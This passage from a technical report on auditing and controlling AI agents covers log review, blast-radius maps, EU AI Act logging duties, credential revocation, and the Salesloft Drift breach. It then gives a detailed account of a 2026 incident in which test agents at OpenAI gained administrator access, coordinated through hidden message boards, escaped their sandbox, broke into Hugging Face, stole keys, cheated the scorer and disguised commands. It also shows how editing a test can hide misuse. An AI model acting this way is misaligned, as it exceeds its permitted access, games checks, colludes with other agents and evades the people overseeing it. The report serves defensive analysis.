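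If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform makes one tool call a minute, together they produce 30,000 × 60 × 24 = 43.2 million records a day, or about 1.3 billion a month. The assumed rate is reasonable because the monthly total is close to the number of decisions Anthropic's monitor checked in August 2026.

The records are fairly easy to store. Six months of records at 2 kilobytes each would take about 16 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Full transcripts need far more space, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* keeps them in a separate store and puts only a pointer and a hash in each record.

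The main difficulty is reading the records. If an automatic monitor flags one in 10,000 actions, people have 4,320 to review each day. At five minutes each, that takes 360 hours, or 45 people working eight-hour days. If 100 of the day's actions were harmful and the monitor caught 90 of them, reviewers would see 47 false alarms for every real one and would start to skim.

Flagged transcripts usually go through a second automated review before any reach a person. At Anthropic, only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts gets that far. At that ratio, 4,320 flags a day would become about two. People could easily review that many, but they would catch very few of the automated reviewer's mistakes, including any caused by instructions hidden in a transcript. The Five Eyes agencies recommend combining automated analysis with human review.

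Random sampling can't fill this gap because, as with training data, it is unlikely to catch rare events. If the monitor misses 10 harmful actions in a day, a sample of 1,000 records has about a 0.02% chance of including one. Anthropic's experience also suggests that sampling has modest benefits. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

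Sampling works better for common faults in the log itself, such as missing approvals, and Marlow uses it for these. Marlow also has a person read every record of a change to graders, pass marks, permissions or the log, since there are only a few a week. For everything else, reviewers look at whole runs instead of single calls, because an agent that splits a token into two pieces and rejoins them later may look harmless at each step.

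### The cost to staff privacy

A log that connects each agent action to an employee is also a detailed record of that employee's work. A year of Dana's records would show when she starts and stops work, what she needs help with and how often her changes fail. A manager could easily use them to judge her performance. Staff who expect that may move some work to personal accounts, which would make the log less complete and Marlow less secure.

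Marlow puts staff numbers in the log instead of names and keeps the list matching numbers to names elsewhere. The security officer and a staff representative must both agree before anyone looks up a name, which slows an investigation by perhaps an hour. In an emergency, Marlow can cut off a run without knowing whose it is. Managers can't use the log for appraisals.

*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete old personal data from a log whose records nobody can remove. The system encrypts the sensitive contents and calculates each record's hash from a fingerprint of them. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents but keeps the record, so the chain can still be verified. The remaining record shows that a decision took place and how it ended. That could still be personal data if someone can connect it to an employee, so Marlow also deletes old entries from its list of names.

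### Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. *Article 12* of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result.

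Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. *Article 19*, in the text published by activeMind.legal, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or have it developed) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change both periods. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work.

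These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that an amendment postponed them. The amendment changed the dates but not the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
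| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

For some Annex I products, the Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law gives equal protection.

Marlow's support agent and a research agent that edits graders probably aren't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the record of Dana's repair. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't prescribe a hash chain or any other cryptographic protection. Six months is also too short to keep training-data records, because a backdoor could be discovered a year after the data containing it was approved. Marlow keeps those records for as long as it uses the model or any model built from it.

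### Anthropic's goal of central records

Anthropic's roadmap sets a goal, "eyes on everything", of having comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. Anthropic also plans to have AI search those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The goal is public but not binding, because Anthropic says its roadmaps can change. It also says it will try to avoid weakening a goal just because it can't meet it.

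Anthropic published an earlier version of the roadmap in May 2026 with the same goal and date. The October version reports progress on several other goals, including one that Anthropic completed early, but has no update on this one, with about ten weeks left before the target date. Anthropic may still be working on it, since the public roadmap redacts some text that employees can see.

As part of another project, Anthropic now signs all internal token traffic to and from its models, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. They help show that nobody altered the text in transit, but they don't show who approved a dataset or changed a grader.

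If Anthropic announces in January that it has met the goal, outsiders will have trouble checking the claim. By Zhao's standard, Anthropic would first have to publish which activities count as critical, what period the records cover and which system writes each record.

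## Estimating how far damage could spread

Besides what an identity has done, which a log can show, Marlow needs to know its blast radius, meaning what it could do if a thief, an insider or a faulty agent misused it. The permission settings show only part of this, because a change to one thing often leads to a change in another. Finding the rest requires working out what misuse could get to in any number of steps, which mathematicians call a reachability question.

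### Drawing the map

Marlow draws each identity and each asset as a point and joins them with four kinds of arrow.

| Arrow | Runs from | Runs to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write | An identity | An asset | An agent edits files in the staging area |
| Can approve | An identity | An asset | The evaluation lead lets a file into the training store |
| Can impersonate | An identity | Another identity | The platform administrator resets her password |
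| Is automatically used by | An asset | An asset or agent | Training reads whatever is in the store |

A single point represents an AI agent, although the agent is both an asset that others can change through its model and an identity that can change things itself.

Direct reach is every asset one step away along a "can write" arrow. Effective reach is every asset found by following all four kinds of arrow as far as they go. The search has five steps.

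1. Start a list with the identity in question.
2. Pick a point on the list that nobody has examined yet and find every arrow leading out of it.
3. Add the points at the other ends, unless they are already on the list.
4. Repeat until there are no unexamined points.
5. Count the assets on the list and add up their values.

The search always finishes, even if the arrows form a loop, because it examines each point only once. If *R*(*i*) is the set of assets that the search finds for identity *i*, and *v*(*a*) is the value of asset *a*, then the blast radius is

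*B*(*i*) = Σ *v*(*a*), summed over every asset *a* in *R*(*i*).

Dividing by the total value of all assets turns this into a share. If every asset has a value of 1, the formula counts assets. Otherwise, each value is a judgement of how much harm a bad change to that asset would do.

This search covers changes, and Marlow runs a second search along read permissions to cover leaks. The two searches overlap when a file contains a password, because anyone who reads it can then act as somebody else. Marlow draws a "can impersonate" arrow for every such reader.

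### An agent that can change one folder

Suppose Marlow gives data cleaning to a new agent whose account can write only to the staging area. Suppose also that Marlow hasn't introduced signed approvals yet, so a nightly job copies everything in staging into the training store. The map has 20 assets, which differ slightly from the 20 in the inventory because the map groups some of the training and test material and adds the live agents and the customer systems they can change. Marlow has given the assets values that total 100.

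| Steps from the cleaning agent | Assets | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staging area | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Approved training store | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Live model | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | Support agent, accounts agent, returns agent | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | Order records, billing, customer accounts, outgoing email, delivery bookings, stock records | 6 | 28 |
| Out of reach | Human ratings, graders, training code and settings, test questions and answers, scoring program, pass marks, tool credentials, audit log | 8 | 46 |

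The agent's direct reach is 1 of 20 assets, or 5%. Its effective reach is 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 12 of 20, or 60%. By value, the increase is proportionally larger, from 1% to 54%.

The route to the billing system is slow but plausible. The agent adds examples in which a certain phrase in a customer's message leads to a refund. The nightly job copies them, the support agent is trained on them in the next run, and it starts paying refunds to anyone who uses the phrase. It might not take many examples, since Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

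The percentages depend on how finely Marlow divides its assets. If it listed the six customer systems as one asset, the same agent would reach 7 of 15, or 47%. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing identities on one map but not for comparing two companies.

### When an approval cuts the chain

Marlow now requires approval before anything moves from the staging area to the training store. Whether this brings the agent's reach back to 1 depends on what the approver checks and whether the agent can get to the store another way.

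| How files leave the staging area | Assets the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| A nightly job copies them | 12 |
| The evaluation lead inspects the files and signs their hash | 1 |
| She signs after reading only a summary that the cleaning agent wrote | 12 |
| An AI reviewer reads the files and may obey instructions hidden in them | 12 |
| She inspects the files, but the support agent also searches staging for answers | 4 |

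In the third arrangement, a different person approves the change, but the agent supplies all the evidence for her decision. In the last, the approval works, but the agent bypasses it. Text in the staging area can mislead the support agent directly, which exposes order records and billing.

A careful inspection removes the arrow only if the approver would notice the problem. If she misses 20% of bad files, the worst case is still 54 points, because a bad file might get through. The average for a bad file is 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 1 = 11.6 points. Marlow records both figures. It uses the worst case to decide which identities need an approval, and the average to compare different kinds of approval.

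### Gatekeeping and composition

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege isn't enough for agents, because reviewing permissions one at a time misses two kinds of power. One is gatekeeping, in which an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others. An AI reviewer at Marlow that had no write access but could approve every promotion would be a gatekeeper. The other is composition, in which an agent's reach depends on what it can get other agents to do.

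Parisel also uses the term "blast radius", but for the distance between two actions, so it isn't a total like *B*(*i*). The company's resources sit on a tree that branches into divisions, departments and teams. If the branches of two resources meet *D* levels below the top, the distance between them is

*F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>.

*F* ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive, and its value depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Each additional level up the tree quadruples the distance. Parisel's worked example mostly uses an *F* of 1.75.

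| Where the two branches meet | *D* | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| In the same team | 3 | 0.014 |
| In the same department, such as finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| In the same division, such as finance and engineering | 1 | 0.219 |
| Only at the top of the company | 0 | 0.875 |

Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if they "meet" and the distance between them is at least a threshold, *θ*, which the organisation chooses. Two agents meet if the first can write something the second can read, or if they can message each other. The distance between them is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. If they exchange messages, all their permissions count. An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it and the agents it reaches along these arrows have permission to do.

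A system passes if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may span more than a set distance, the organisation must have authorised every arrow, and no two agents may combine influence and approval in a risky way or join areas the organisation wants to keep apart.

One of Parisel's examples shows why the distance limit isn't enough. One agent requests a release by writing evidence into a review queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to approve it. Each agent's effective autonomy spans 0.219, well under the example's limit of 0.5. The last condition still flags them, because the requester can influence the agent that rules on its request. Marlow has the same problem when its evaluation lead relies on the cleaning agent's summary.

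However, the threshold can remove links from chains like Marlow's. The cleaning agent can write only to staging, and the nightly job, if Marlow enters it as an agent, reads only staging. Because the distance from a resource to itself is zero, any threshold above zero leaves no arrow between the agent and the job, and the search stops after 1 of 20 assets. Parisel intends this, reasoning that ordinary permission checks should cover a single shared resource. But the harm at Marlow comes from several narrow links in a row. Setting *θ* to zero restores them all, though somebody must then authorise many more arrows.

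Parisel acknowledges other limits. The model puts zero distance between reading a file and deleting it, ignores time, and covers only secrecy and tampering, not outages. The example company is invented, and nobody has yet shown how many of the flagged pairs in a real company would deserve attention.

### If influence runs both ways

Parisel assumes that influence runs in both directions between agents that message each other, even if only one of them gives instructions. The agent that hands out the work reads the reply, which could contain a hidden instruction. With shared files, influence runs only from the writer to the reader.

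This caution could make the exercise useless if it made everything look reachable. Parisel's worked example can't show whether it does, because none of its agents exchange messages, but Marlow's map can. Suppose the evaluation lead's inspection is in place, so the cleaning agent reaches only staging. Suppose the support agent then starts sending the cleaning agent requests to correct help articles, and also hands jobs to the accounts agent and the returns agent.

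If influence runs only in the direction of the instructions, the cleaning agent still reaches 1 asset. If it runs both ways, the cleaning agent can influence the support agent through its replies, and through the support agent it can influence the other two agents and all six customer systems, so it reaches 10 of the 20 assets. The training store, the model and the eight assets that were out of reach before stay out of reach.

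If influence is assumed to run in both directions, a single agent that coordinates all the others connects every agent to every other. With one coordinator and ten workers, there are 110 ordered pairs of agents. Only the 10 pairs that start with the coordinator are connected if influence follows the instructions, but all 110 are if it runs both ways, and the map no longer helps to decide which worker to restrict first. The two-way assumption is still useful for comparing designs, because splitting the same workers evenly between two coordinators that can't message each other reduces the connected pairs to 60 out of 132, or 45%.

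Marlow runs the search both ways, and the results for the cleaning agent differ by nine assets. It could remove most of that risk by limiting the agent's replies to fixed fields, such as the number of articles corrected, which leave no room for an instruction. Parisel's model can't account for such a filter, so Marlow would have to delete the return arrow by hand and record why.

### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

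In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a website chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records, and to other services.

In its first notice, published on 20 August and still on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce and assured them that the issue "does not impact any Drift customers who do not integrate with Salesforce". It repeated this in a later notice as something it had determined. On 26 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported the same limit in Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, attributing it to Salesloft and to the data available at the time.

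The notice was wrong to confine the problem to Salesforce. According to the security company Sophos (2025), Salesloft confirmed on 27 August that all Drift integrations could be affected. A day later, Larsen and colleagues told every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. They had found that an attacker used tokens for another integration, Drift Email, to open mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, 11 days before the notice. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the thieves had valid tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

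Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but one email account was exposed through Drift Email. Elastic would have missed this exposure if it had checked only Salesforce.

Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, traced the attack to March. The attacker first got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. A map would show an arrow from that environment to every service that any customer had connected, but the first notice covered only Salesforce. That narrow finding is understandable, because Salesloft may not have known by 20 August how far the attacker had got. But it could have told customers that it had confirmed misuse at Salesforce and hadn't yet ruled out misuse at the other services.

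Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and published an unusually full account. The stolen token let the attacker read the company's support cases, into which some customers had pasted passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, each a possible way into a customer's account. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. Effective reach is an upper limit on the damage, and the attacker apparently didn't reach that limit here.

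Other victims may have fared worse. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) reports that the delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026. Another outlet linked the incident to data from the Drift thefts. A security executive told IT Brew that attackers appear to have taken other keys from victims' records. Cancelling Drift's tokens didn't disable those keys, which the executive said work until each customer replaces them.

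The Drift theft may have led to another attack less than three months later. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach* describes a similar attack through Gainsight, itself a victim of the Drift theft. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce customers. Gainsight hadn't explained how the attackers got its customers' tokens, so the connection is only a possibility.

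### Six distortions

A search can only be as accurate as the map it uses. Each row below removes something from Marlow's map or records and compares the resulting estimate with the actual situation. The first row assumes that the nightly job still copies files automatically.

| What Marlow leaves out | Estimate | Real position |
|---|---|---|
| An identity: the nightly job | Cleaning agent reaches 1 asset | 12 assets |
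| A shared credential: one login for the three customer-facing agents | Support agent can change 2 systems | 6 systems |
| An approval right: an AI reviewer that approves promotions | Reviewer reaches 0 assets | 11 assets |
| A stale permission: the pilot agent's old access | Pilot agent reaches 0 assets | 13 assets |
| Logs for 4 of the 12 assets reached | 2 assets changed | Between 2 and 6 |
| Later models: two successors trained on the live model's output | 1 model affected | Up to 3 |

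Missing identities always make the estimate too low, but how much depends on where the gap is. If the nightly job is left out, the search misses everything beyond staging. If the returns agent is left out, the search misses only that agent and its two systems, and the total falls from 12 to 9. Marlow should therefore look hardest for missing identities near the start of long chains, which are usually scheduled jobs. Borah writes that most organisations need days to work out what a misused agent's token could reach, because nobody wrote it down. His maturity scale lowers the blast radius rating from "critical" to "high" once an organisation has listed its agents, although the list itself removes no permissions.

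Sharing a credential can make the estimate too low before an incident and too high afterwards. Someone who looks at the support agent's job will count two systems, but the login it shares with two other agents gives access to six. After an incident, the work of all three agents is suspect, so the damage can look larger than it was.

An estimate that leaves out approval rights can miss reviewers entirely, because they may have no write permissions. The table's count of 11 assets depends on somebody proposing a bad file for the reviewer to approve. That condition is easily met at Marlow, where anyone can propose a file.

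Someone who works from job descriptions instead of permission settings will miss stale permissions and underestimate how far damage could spread. Marlow's leftover pilot agent can reach the human ratings as well as the 12 assets open to the cleaning agent. It writes directly to the training store, so the evaluation lead's approval doesn't stop it.

A real case of this kind came to light in June 2026 at Klue, a market-intelligence company. *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers got in with a long-dormant credential that Klue had created for an integration prototype and then abandoned. They changed Klue's code to collect the tokens customers used to connect nine named services, including Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at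 least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the breach had affected them, although an estimate based on the prototype's purpose would have put the potential damage at zero.

Missing logs don't change what an identity can reach, but they make it harder to tell what it did reach. In the table, Marlow's records confirm that two assets changed and six didn't. The other four have no logs, so an accurate report gives a range of two to six changed assets. Reporting only two would treat missing evidence as proof that nothing else changed, while reporting six would assume that all four did. Cloudflare narrowed its own range after an attacker copied its support cases in just over three minutes and then deleted the record of the export job. The company used other logs that survived to reconstruct the theft and establish that the attacker hadn't taken attachments.

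Later models make the damage last longer. Suppose a thief uses the cleaning agent's account for two days before Marlow cancels it, and the model trained on his files stays live for 180 days. Customers are exposed for 90 times as long as the account was. If that model also writes practice conversations for its successor, the fault may pass to the next model even after the original files are gone. This varies from case to case, so the table uses "up to". Marlow draws an "is automatically used by" arrow from each model to any dataset it helps to write, so the search finds its successors automatically.

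Mistakes can also make the estimate too high. A map may still show a withdrawn permission, or include an arrow that no attacker could use in practice. These errors waste reviewers' time, but they are easier to find than missing arrows, because the owner of an unfairly restricted account tends to complain.

### Whoever can change the test

Marlow decides how strictly to control an identity by multiplying its blast radius by the chance of misuse. The blast radius comes from the permission settings. For an AI agent, the estimated chance of misuse comes largely from tests, so anyone who can edit a test can change that estimate without changing any permissions.

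Suppose Marlow runs the cleaning agent 200 times in a copy of its systems, with files still moving automatically, and the agent misuses its access in 20 runs. The expected harm is 10% × 54 = 5.4 points per task. Somebody then edits the scoring program so that it overlooks misuse that the agent later reverses. The count falls to 2 runs, and the expected harm falls to 0.54 points. The agent and its permissions have not changed, but its managers now seem to have a good reason to relax its controls.

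The table of values understates this power. It gives the scoring program 4 points out of 100, so an account that can edit only that program has a blast radius of 4 points. Marlow can correct part of the error by adding an arrow from the scoring program to the live model, since test results determine which model goes live. The account then reaches the model, its three agents and their six systems, and its blast radius rises to 4 + 8 + 12 + 28 = 52 points.

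The arrow can't correct the rest of the map, because the same program may supply the chance of misuse for every agent on it. One edit could make them all look ten times safer. Marlow's measure of how often its reviewers miss something can also be skewed, because it depends on a batch of deliberately bad changes. Picking easy examples for that batch can lower the measured miss rate from 20% to 2%, which makes the evaluation lead's approval look like a much stronger barrier than it is.

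Marlow therefore bases its controls on reach alone, not the chance of misuse, for any identity that can change a test. For the other identities, it checks the chance of misuse against a second test, which the outside adviser keeps and no Marlow account can edit. This test can be small. Fifty runs will include at least three cases of misuse about 89% of the time if the true rate is 10%, but only about 1.4% of the time if it is 1%. If the adviser's test found at least three cases, Marlow would examine its own scoring program before trusting the lower figure.

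## Withdrawing access and stopping runs, with the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

If the adviser's test shows that the cleaning agent often misuses its access, somebody has to withdraw that access, perhaps in the middle of a run. Anyone who has copied the agent's credentials can still use them after the run is stopped. Revoking a credential removes one permission, but the agent keeps running and may have others. Responders usually need to do both, often before they know what went wrong.

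### Who may stop, revoke and restart

Marlow makes it easy to stop a run and harder to restart one.

| Action | Who may take it | What the record contains | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run or an agent | Any one person on duty, or the automatic monitor | The alert, the time and the identities the run was using | Security officer, next working day |
| Leave a run going after a serious alert | Two people, one from outside the team that wants the results | The evidence that the alert was false | Security officer, the same day |
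| Revoke a credential | Its owner or the person on duty | Every other credential issued from it | Security officer, next working day |
| Open the emergency credential | The person on duty | The reason and every command | Security officer and outside adviser, within a day |
| Restart | Evaluation lead and outside adviser | What caused the alert and what has changed since | Security officer, after a week |

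The second row is there because an engineer who looks at an alert and does nothing would otherwise leave no record. It also requires anyone who wants to continue the run to justify doing so. Suppose stopping a run wastes $20,000 of computing, while ignoring a real intrusion costs $1 million. Stopping is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the alert is real is above 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2%. An engineer responding in the middle of the night can rarely rule out a 2% chance. The rule covers only serious alerts because if one alert in 1,000 were real, stopping for each one would waste far more money than it saved.

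The emergency credential is for times when the ordinary login service is down or an attacker controls it. It can be used to stop runs, revoke credentials and restore an approved version, but not to sign a release or edit the log. Marlow replaces it after every use, in case the person who used it kept a copy.

### What revocation can't undo

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far an action has got. If Marlow's support agent hasn't yet sent a refund request, revoking its credential prevents the refund. Once the billing system has the request, only the billing system can cancel it. If the connection fails before the billing system replies, Marlow doesn't know whether the customer received the money. It should treat the refund as paid until the billing system confirms otherwise, or it may pay twice. Revocation also can't recall a delivered email or delete data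 the agent has already copied.

### When agents have delegated to one another

Revocation becomes harder when an agent gets its authority from more than one source. Suppose Marlow's training agent and test agent both authorise the same search agent, which passes some of its work to a summary agent at the labelling vendor. If Marlow then withdraws the training agent's delegation, the search agent should keep working because the test agent still authorises it.

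Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for such cases, which Zhou and Zhang include in their November 2026 survey. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a trusted starting point. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have such a chain in the map *G*, and *R* is the set of delegations withdrawn, the agents that lose their authority are

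reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *R*).

This requires running the kind of search Marlow uses for blast radius twice, once with the delegations in place and once without them. The table compares the result with three simpler methods.

| What Marlow withdraws | Who should lose authority | Cut everything downstream | Cut only agents in Marlow's own register | Handle each withdrawal separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
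| Training agent's delegation; the test agent's remains | Nobody | Search, summary | Search | Nobody |
| Training agent's delegation, when it was the only one | Search, summary | Search, summary | Search | Search, summary |
| Both delegations at once | Search, summary | Search, summary | Search | Nobody |

Cutting off every downstream agent also stops those that still have valid authority. Using only Marlow's register misses the vendor's agent. Handling the withdrawals separately fails in the last row because each is calculated as if the other delegation were still in place, so the search agent keeps its access after losing both delegations.

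Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building systems of agents, running each 20 times. Agents with more than one source of authority appeared in 13 of the 25, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples. In larger artificial networks, cutting off everything downstream wrongly stopped an average of 5.9 to 79.7 agents, depending on the network. The tests replayed recorded or generated delegations, so they don't show how often live systems make these mistakes.

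Each delegation and revocation is signed, so the vendor can check the result without asking a central server. However, the vendor can act only on revocations it has received, and VERA doesn't deal with slow or blocked delivery. The rule also assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If an agent needs two approvals, losing either should stop it, which requires a different calculation.

The rule suits a delegation that has ended for ordinary reasons. But if Marlow suspects that someone has taken over the search agent, a delegation from the test agent that is still in force is no reason to leave the search agent running. Liu and colleagues accept that coarser methods, such as revoking everything an agent holds, are appropriate after a key is compromised.

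### A credential that many runs shared

In the incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the agents had no official delegations to revoke. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. The agents needed to install software packages, which they got from an internal package store that ran JFrog's Artifactory.

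Many research workloads (jobs running on OpenAI's research computers) were designed to share one credential for the store, so responders couldn't use it to identify or cut off a single agent. The credential also let agents leave files, which they began using in May as notes to one another. The notes became a message board without anyone exploiting a flaw. A map of official delegations would have shown no connection between these agents, although they could all write to the same store.

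The table compares what responders believed at each stage with what later proved true. OpenAI doesn't fully report the responders' thinking, so some entries in the middle column are inferred from their actions.

| Date | What responders seem to have believed | What proved true |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An evaluation was misusing the package store, but could continue | Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before |
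| 5 July | Agents had compromised the store, and a rebuild with new restrictions would fix it | The store had other unknown flaws, and the models had learned to look for them |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations could safely resume | Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face: an unknown party's agents had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials | OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories |
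| 17 July | OpenAI: its data might be among the data affected at Hugging Face | Its own agents had carried out the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI: something unusual was happening in its package store, with no known link to Hugging Face | The same series of evaluations lay behind both, and agents took control of a research cluster that day |

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents exploited an unknown flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access, then created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a check of which services on a network respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

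OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce attacks, so a real attack may have looked like the test working. The advice was still a serious mistake in hindsight, because the responders had a correct alert and a largely correct diagnosis.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team had already seen an agent using the board, and instances of forbidden internet access, in late May. Staff had now come across the board twice, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it. Marlow's rule for leaving a run going might have helped, because it would have produced a signed record of agents communicating through the store, and the July responders could have found it.

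Agents kept administrator access for just under nine days before OpenAI opened a security incident, which it did only after an outage revealed the problem.

### The revocations of 5 July and the restart

Heavy use by the agents brought the store down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, along with added programs that could run commands. The responders took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, and told JFrog about the flaw. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July.

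These were sensible repairs to the faults responders had found, but none changed the models. Some of the agents that returned to the store ran on an internal research model that had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and started another board that afternoon.

The new board didn't depend on the credential that OpenAI had removed. According to OpenAI, an agent created it using requests that needed no login. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough. Revoking a stolen login doesn't stop an agent from using a system that accepts requests without one.

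Marlow's restart record has to cover the cause of an incident as well as the repairs. Having to explain why agents were writing to a package store might have delayed OpenAI's restart, though the responders had little reason to ask while they thought they were dealing with an outage and one compromised service.

### Two investigations of one break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could use them. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

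Hugging Face detected the attack itself, with the help of language models that sorted its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a swarm of autonomous agents run by a party the company couldn't yet identify. By then, Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox they had used as a base.

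On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its records contained the address of OpenAI's package store. Both facts suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

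METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, then examined what the agents had done and found that about 1,200 had used the main board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. These assignments gave the agents no permissions, so OpenAI could revoke only the agents' own access.

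The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the joint work, reports that agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They kept going because they expected the scorer to also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't check this.

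METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI found that its graders' and monitors' logs were unaffected. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since they may concern different records, but an investigator would be unwise to rely on the transcript alone.

The independent work covers only part of the incident because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. The account of the advice on 27 June and the later clean-up therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details before its technical report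 came out, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

### The alert of 19 July and the clean-up

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package store. OpenAI's timeline shows that a lot happened before responders began stopping the runs.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
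| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that hosts the store | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool itself, so Marlow keeps its emergency credential on a hardware device in a safe, not in the service that holds its other secrets.

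Leftover key material had let the agents become administrators again. On 13 July, agents had stolen the store's signing key, which can create new credentials that the store accepts as genuine. They left the encrypted key and the means to decrypt it in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. Six days later, agents running on a different model used these to make their own administrator credential. The company has to replace the key and reject everything signed with the old one, because whoever has the old key can make another credential even after accounts are deleted.

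In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and shut down six sets of containers that models had started. Removing the accounts was necessary but wouldn't have been enough on its own, so OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

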